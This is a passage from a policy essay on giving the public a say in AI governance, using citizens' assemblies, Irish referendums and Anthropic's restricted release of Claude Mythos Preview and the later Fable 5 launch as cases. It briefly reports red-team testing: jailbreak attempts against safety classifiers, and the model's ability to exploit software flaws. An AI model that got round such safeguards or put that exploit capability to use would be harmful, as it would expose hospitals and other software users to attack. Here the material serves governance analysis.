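
### Whoever organises it chooses the question

Critics of assemblies and forums object that the organiser picks the question and can then ignore the answer. A company might ask the public how friendly its chatbot should be, but not whether to release it at all. The company gets credit for listening whether or not it acts on the answer.

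One reply is to let participants set the agenda. The Swiss assembly chose its own five issues, which makes it hard to accuse the organisers of avoiding an awkward question. But its proposals range from cybercrime to amateur theatre, and no single authority could respond to them all. A narrower question produces an answer that someone can act on, but gives the organiser more control. A parliament or a group of petitioners could set the question, rather than the company being judged.

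Organisers can also promise beforehand how they will respond, as L2 requires, but this helps only if they face consequences for breaking the promise. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised a citizens' convention on climate that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". He rejected some of them, and the government weakened others. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

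Ovadya and colleagues argue for comparing organisations with their own past rather than with an ideal, because organisations need practice before they can safely hand over more power. This argument would be more convincing if companies were moving up the scale, but the forums that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI ran between 2023 and 2025 all remained advisory. A company that already gets good publicity at L1 has little reason to go further.

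The paper does give companies a reason to share some decisions, which is that heavy regulation or a loss of public trust would be worse for them. That is probably true when the threat of regulation is serious. OpenAI made concessions in California once it faced a well-funded ballot initiative, but an advisory forum does not create that kind of pressure. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that promote public deliberation, and two work for Meta, so they have some interest in seeing these forums succeed.

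Others object that elected governments should regulate AI and that company forums distract from that work. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments act slowly, that some are undemocratic, and that AI companies operate across borders. The last point is the strongest, because a company can recruit participants in every country where people use its model. But a global forum has no parliament or court to make the company act on its recommendations.

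### Whether outsiders accept an assembly's conclusions

The 40 people in Lausanne spent four days on AI, while the rest of the region took no part. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that assemblies ask outsiders for a kind of blind deference. Members change their minds because of what they hear, but neighbours who didn't hear it have no particular reason to follow. The Swiss exit survey illustrates this problem. If participants grew fonder of AI because they learned more about it, their new opinion deserves some weight, but someone who wasn't there can't easily tell whether the change came from learning or from the speakers' influence.

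The usual reply is that people often trust others who have studied a question, as they do with juries. A study in Northern Ireland by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien partly supports this. People who saw an assembly's members as similar to themselves tended to consider the assembly more legitimate. This is one argument for choosing members by lot, though people who already like the idea of assemblies may also be quicker to see the members as similar to themselves.

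The government's response to the recommendations seems to matter at least as much. Van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere published an experiment in 2023 in which 3,102 Belgians read about different ways of making a decision. Compared with when politicians decided without a citizens' panel, political support was higher when the government adopted a panel's recommendations in full and lower when it did not adopt them.

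The experiment used descriptions rather than a real dispute, so the effects could be weaker in practice. But if its findings hold, an advisory assembly is risky for its organiser, and a government that doesn't intend to follow the advice would do better not to ask for it. The Belgian AI panel may have avoided a backlash only because so few people had heard of it, but that would also have limited its ability to persuade the public to accept a decision.

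### Following an assembly with a referendum

Ireland gives people outside its citizens' assemblies the final vote on constitutional changes. An assembly studies a question and makes a recommendation, the government and parliament decide how to respond, and any change to the constitution must then go to a referendum. Two bodies that included members of the public, and a later assembly on gender equality, led to six such referendums.

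| Year | Proposal | Voted Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62.1% |
| 2015 | Lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21 | 26.9% |
| 2018 | Allow parliament to legalise abortion | 66.4% |
| 2018 | Remove the offence of blasphemy | 64.9% |
| 2024 | Extend the constitution's idea of family beyond marriage | 32.3% |
| 2024 | Replace the article on women's duties in the home with one on care | 26.1% |

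Accounts of the Irish model usually focus on marriage and abortion, where voters approved the recommendations by large margins. In 2017, 64% of the assembly's members supported legal abortion without restriction as to reason, close to the share of voters who later approved the change. Politicians could see from this that a position many of them thought too radical might win. It is less certain that the assembly changed many votes, because Irish opinion had been moving that way for years.

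The three defeats are at least as informative. Only half of the first body's members had supported lowering the minimum age for presidents, so its defeat was unsurprising. An assembly's reputation also does not carry over to a text that politicians have rewritten. Before the 2024 vote on care, the assembly had proposed obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support carers, but the government weakened this to say only that the state would "strive" to support them. Some people who wanted more support for carers therefore voted No.

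Politicians also decide which recommendations reach a ballot. In an exchange reproduced in Marc Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens’ Assembly on Education*, the Taoiseach, or prime minister, pointed out that neither the government nor parliament has to accept every recommendation. The Oireachtas's *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) describes the assemblies as independent of government, but that independence does not extend to what happens to their work afterwards.

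An Irish assembly on AI would probably not lead to a referendum. Abortion went to a vote because the constitution restricted it, whereas most rules on AI are ordinary laws that parliament can change without a referendum. The European Union's AI Act also applies directly in Ireland, so neither an Irish assembly nor Irish voters could rewrite it. An assembly could still advise on matters that Ireland controls, such as how its schools and hospitals use AI.

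The combination can also work in the opposite order, with a panel examining a measure already on the ballot. Oregon has done this for some citizens' initiatives. About 20 voters chosen by lot spent several days questioning both sides, then wrote a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. A panel like this could have helped in Harwood, where the leader of the losing side blamed the defeat on the town's description of his measure. Voters would have had an account written by neither the council nor the petitioners.

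## The release of Claude Mythos Preview: could the public have decided?

None of the assemblies or company forums could decide whether a company released a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to selected organisations. Nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to everyone. It did not consult the public on either decision.

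### Nine weeks from restriction to general release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour check that it would not damage the company's own systems, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (previously undiscovered software flaws) in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders can use that ability to fix flaws, but attackers can also use it to break in. Anthropic feared that a general release would speed up attacks, so on 7 April it offered the model only to partners, for defensive work.

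The restriction was voluntary. American law did not require Anthropic to get permission for a release, and Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

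The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and called it "a step up over previous frontier models", according to a summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The institute's findings support Anthropic's concern but not the most alarming descriptions of the model.

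On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5, for approved users, has some of these safeguards removed. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards in general, but the British institute made progress towards one in a short test.

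Anthropic's head of product management told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. A company about to sell shares has a commercial reason to release its best model, even if it believes the model is safe.

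### Who had a say

Anthropic briefed senior American officials and parts of the industry before the April release, a source told RTÉ. About a week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety with the heads of large technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks, but that CISA did not have access to the model two weeks after the launch.

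The White House later opposed Anthropic's plan to give 120 companies access, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). There is no record of a public consultation. Anthropic had surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), but that survey covered their hopes and fears for AI in general.

On 12 June, three days after the general release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government issued the order even though it had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, according to Anthropic's account in Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5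 after US directive*.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process was transparent, fair and set out in law, but argued that this order did not meet that standard. Losers tend to judge a procedure more harshly than winners, so Anthropic might have complained about a better process too. But outsiders had trouble following this one. When the government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, Axios could not establish what Anthropic had changed (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

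Americans had an indirect say, since they had elected the president whose administration gave the order. Nobody had voted on rules for how the administration could act on AI models, because hardly any existed.

### One ballot cycle, five releases

The table lists these events alongside the timetable of OpenAI's California chatbot initiative, which would have gone to voters in November if the company had not dropped it.

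| Date | Anthropic's models | California initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | | OpenAI's lawyer files the first version |
| 10 February 2026 | | The attorney general clears the merged version for signature gathering |
| 24 February | Staff start using Mythos Preview | |
| 7 April | Selected organisations get Mythos Preview | |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release | |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
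| 25 June | | Last day to qualify for the ballot |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | |
| 3 November | | Election day |

The step from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 took 63 days, from 7 April to 9 June. A single ballot cycle takes 333 days from first filing to election day, about five times as long.

That counts only the top models of one company. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in those nine weeks, the second in late May according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Counting those, it launched something new every three weeks, or about 16 times per ballot cycle. Nine weeks is a small sample and may have been unusually busy, but if the usual pace were half as fast, a ballot cycle would still span about eight launches.

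A campaign that started in response to Mythos Preview would have been even later. OpenAI's initiative took 67 days from first filing to clearance, partly because the merger changed its text. If an initiative filed on 7 April had taken as long, its supporters could have started collecting signatures on 13 June, with 12 days left to gather the required 546,651. By then Fable 5 had already come out and gone offline. Unless the governor called a special election, the next chance to vote would have been in November 2028, more than two and a half years after the announcement.

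Other instruments are faster but still too slow. Trenton's residents voted 118 days after filing their petition, not counting the time they spent gathering signatures. Britain's copyright consultation was open for ten weeks, a week longer than the period between the two Anthropic releases.

Asking people questions can be very quick. An AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. But people also need time to learn about a proposal, hear the case against it and organise, and software speeds up those steps much less.

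### Whose vote

Even a fast vote would need an electorate. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which for Mythos Preview is an enormous group. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never heard of Anthropic. Restricting access may also harm them if the firm that maintains the hospital's software does not have early access.

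The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it would, if applied consistently, give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and nobody knows beforehand which one will, so the electorate has to include everyone who might be affected. Goodin thought this was a reason to take global democracy seriously, though others see it as a reason to drop the principle.

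Voting cannot settle who should be in the electorate, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on that. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In practice people rely on existing borders, but the effects of a frontier model cross them.

Suppose Californians had voted in June on whether Anthropic, a San Francisco company, could release Fable 5 anywhere. People in Kenya could not have voted, but a Yes would have exposed them to any attacks the model made easier, and a No would have denied them its help with programming or research. The American order of 12 June had the same defect, since it cut off users around the world to protect one country's security.

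A narrower principle gives a vote to everyone a law binds. On this view, Californians may decide what companies offer in California, as they do for cars or medicines, and other places may decide differently. This is easier to defend, but people using the model elsewhere could still attack Californians. And a company that finds it hard to separate one group of users from the rest may apply the rule to all of them, as Anthropic did in June.

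### What voters could be told

Voters choosing whether to release Mythos Preview would have wanted to know how dangerous it was, and an official voter guide could easily have included some of the evidence. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave the model and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

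The strongest evidence had to stay secret because more than 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unfixed, and criminals could have used descriptions of them to plan attacks. Carlini and colleagues admit that this secrecy makes some of their claims hard to verify.

Anthropic's partial solution was to publish hashes of certain documents. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check that it produces the same code. A match proves that the company had the document in April and that nobody has altered it since. Until the document is released, though, the hash doesn't prove that what it describes is serious.

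Anthropic promised to publish these details within 135 days of reporting each flaw, so details of any flaw reported by 7 April were due by 20 August. Voters in November could therefore have judged the April claims much better than voters in April, but their vote would have come almost seven months after the decision.

A citizens' panel could see more than the general public, because officials could vet its members and show them the secret evidence in private, as courts sometimes do with jurors. Everyone else would then have to trust the panel without knowing what had persuaded it, which makes Lafont's objection about blind deference stronger than it is for an ordinary assembly.

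Secrecy also appeals to a company that wants to exaggerate its product or an official who wants to avoid criticism. The British institute's tests were useful here because it had no model to sell.

### What a "no" would bind

A city has very little power over a model. It can refuse permission for a building or stop its own staff from using a chatbot, but it cannot keep a model away from its residents.

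An American state can regulate what companies offer within its borders, as California did with Adam's Law, but the federal government has been trying to limit such laws. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that seeks to counter state rules on AI, and a March 2026 framework that recommends that Congress adopt a unified federal approach. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, but an act of Congress could override one. If that happened, a state referendum on a frontier model might end like Cumaral's vote on oil, with a higher authority ruling that the voters had no power to decide.

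A national "no" would be far more effective in the country where the developer is based than elsewhere. The June order cut off users everywhere almost at once because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls. A "no" in Britain or Ireland could keep the product out of local shops and offices but could not stop someone abroad from using it against a British hospital.

No country can decide whether a foreign developer releases a model. If a Chinese company trained a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an American vote could do little more than restrict its sale in the United States. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because their makers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run a copy.

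A vote against release is therefore more likely to delay a capability than to prevent it. Such a delay can be very useful. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to secure the most important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. The programmer Simon Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, agreed that the software industry needed the time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). But a delay helps only if it starts before the release, and no public vote could have started in time.

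### Voting on rules and leaving releases to an accountable body

The timing problem mostly disappears if people vote on standing rules and someone else applies them to each model. Voters could decide, for example, whether to forbid the general release of any model that would give an unskilled person serious help with a cyberattack, unless a safety board has approved its safeguards. The board would have 30 days to decide and would have to publish its reasons. The company could appeal to a court, and the legislature could dismiss the board's members.

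Under this rule, Anthropic could have submitted Fable 5 on 10 May and still released it on 9 June. The board would have had to decide whether the British institute's progress towards a jailbreak was a reason to delay the release. Voters could not sensibly have made that decision, but they could have decided beforehand how cautious the board should be and who had to prove what.

The rule should also specify whether a missed deadline by the board counts as approval or refusal. A slow or underfunded board will let everything through if the default is approval. If the default is refusal, the company needs explicit approval before it can start, as the owners of the Zwentendorf plant did.

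A rule would also have to specify which kinds of deployment it covers. A rule that covered only general release would not have applied on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff started working with Mythos Preview, or on 7 April, when the partners got it. Covering internal use would make the rule much more intrusive, but Anthropic was worried enough about internal use to check the model before allowing it.

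The American government has already sought early access to some AI models without putting the question to a public vote. An order of 2 June called for a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to determine which models were "covered", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). It also set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models 30 days before release. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, note that agencies had until 1 August to design the framework and that joining would be voluntary.

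Ten days after signing, the same administration restricted Fable 5 by other means. Later that month it also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A voluntary framework evidently did not settle who could authorise a release. A classified test would also make it hard for voters to see whether officials were applying a rule as voters had intended.

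Rules also go out of date. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score on most of their existing tests, so a threshold based on one of those scores would soon have stopped distinguishing between models. A rule that names the harm and lets the board choose the tests would last longer, but a vaguer rule shifts more of the decision from the voters to the board.

Voting on rules does not solve the problems of the electorate or foreign developers. It also moves some of the dispute to appointments, since a company that loses the vote can still try to get sympathetic people onto the board. Choosing a few members by lot would make this harder.

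### Three proposals for a public say

The best-known demand for public consent concerns systems more capable than any that companies have released. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

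The statement puts the burden on developers, because they can't proceed until the public agrees. But it doesn't explain how to measure buy-in. A poll, a referendum and a global assembly could give different results, and the statement doesn't specify whether 55% support in the United States would be enough if most people elsewhere objected. A call for a ban can leave these questions open, but a law would have to specify a procedure and an electorate.

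Landemore, who has helped to design citizens' assemblies, proposes a global process in three tiers. In the first, AI models would interview as many people as possible within months and draft a short statement of what AI should and should not do. In the second, people would discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third and slowest tier would consist of local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, and a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

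She would use the AI companies' own products for the first tier, because no government can reach as many people. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users. She acknowledges that the result would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them instead of starting again.

That reply works better for the later tiers than for the first. Chatbot users have chosen to use AI, so people who refuse to use it would be largely missing. As in Britain's copyright consultation, more responses would not correct this. The companies would also be running a consultation about themselves. Landemore recognises this second problem and wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

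The resulting text would be binding only in the way that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but countries that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint research or computer chips. Landemore expects such a norm to become more influential over decades. It might influence what companies build in the 2040s, but it would not have settled anything about Fable 5.

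Frazier (2026), who teaches AI law at the University of Texas, makes a smaller and more enforceable proposal in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. One hundred Americans chosen by lot would serve for two years after three months of briefings. They would pick three constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic uses for Claude, from candidates submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts.

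Members of Frazier's council would choose from existing texts, so they would not need to write technical rules. With 100 members, the council also would not depend on turnout, unlike Facebook's votes on its own policies, which failed because few users took part. Frazier expects few companies to give up government business. But Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration by refusing to let the military use its software without conditions, so at least one developer will risk that business over terms it dislikes.

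The main limitation of a constitution for the Mythos Preview decision is that it governs how a model behaves, not who can use it. Anthropic restricted access because of what attackers could do with the model. Even if a council insisted that models refuse to help criminals, someone would still have to judge whether a particular model's refusals were reliable enough for a general release.

### Competence, speed and rivalry between states

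Much of the decision in April was about who should bear a risk. Under a ten-week restriction, a hospital might be safer while a small security firm lost customers, and software experts have no special knowledge of how to weigh those interests. Critics of direct democracy conclude that voters should leave AI to experts because few voters can assess a jailbreak. This is a good objection to voting on single releases but a much weaker one to voting on rules.

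AI might also help people understand what they are voting on. In an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, about half of the respondents wanted an AI that explained community issues but left the decision to them, and under 4% wanted an AI to decide for them. The 1,103 participants were mostly under 35 and came from an online panel, so they do not represent the world's population. The survey also measured what people want, so it does not show whether an AI's help would be good.

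Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, doubts that public bodies are ready to supervise such tools, because most lack the staff to check them and depend on private suppliers. A summary of thousands of comments may leave out a minority's concern without anyone noticing. If the vote were about Anthropic or OpenAI, and the tool explaining the question ran on one of their models, voters would have good reason to want an independent check.

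Supporters of public involvement can respond to the objection that there is too little time for it by pointing out that companies set the pace. Anthropic chose to wait nine weeks and could have waited twenty. A law requiring a pause would allow more time for public involvement, although even six months would be too short for a California ballot initiative.

During a longer pause in one country, developers elsewhere may catch up, and every government can use that argument to avoid pausing first. Officials clearly had this rivalry in mind in June, when a Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had protected security while keeping America's lead in AI.

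The events of that month suggest that the argument has limits. The same government took the country's most capable public model off the market for 18 days, so it evidently considered a short delay acceptable. A company can also still use a model in its own research while the release is delayed. Long delays would cost more, because companies fund the next model partly with revenue from the last one.

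### AI-made persuasion in referendums

AI systems can try to persuade the people voting on AI. The political scientist David Altman thinks this could ruin citizen-initiated votes altogether. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that such votes work as a safety valve for public anger only where people hear competing arguments and civil society is strong.

He expects AI to remove three obstacles that once limited the number of initiatives. A model can draft a legally sound text, which used to require lawyers. Software can direct volunteers to the people most likely to sign. During the campaign, AI can write a different message for each voter, so that a pensioner and a student hear unrelated arguments for the same measure and never join a common debate. Fake online supporters can make a small campaign look like a mass movement.

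Altman illustrates this with an imagined European referendum in 2029. His argument is a forecast, not an experimental result, and a case in California offers limited evidence against its first step. Alexander Oldham used chatbots to help draft his two initiatives, but neither went to a vote. Easier drafting may lead to many more proposals without many more of them reaching a vote.

Personalised persuasion seems a more serious danger, especially when the measure concerns AI companies. One side in such a campaign would own the most capable persuasion tools, or at least know them best. The losers could reasonably wonder whether AI persuasion had decided the result, and Altman fears that this doubt would remain even after an honest count.

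His remedies include labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for large fake campaigns, and independent auditors who can inspect the systems that campaigns use. He admits that labels are easy to remove. He also proposes a compulsory cooling-off period between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote, to give journalists and opponents time to answer false claims. A vote on a single release is already too slow, and this period would make it slower, but a few extra months would matter very little for a standing rule that might last ten years.
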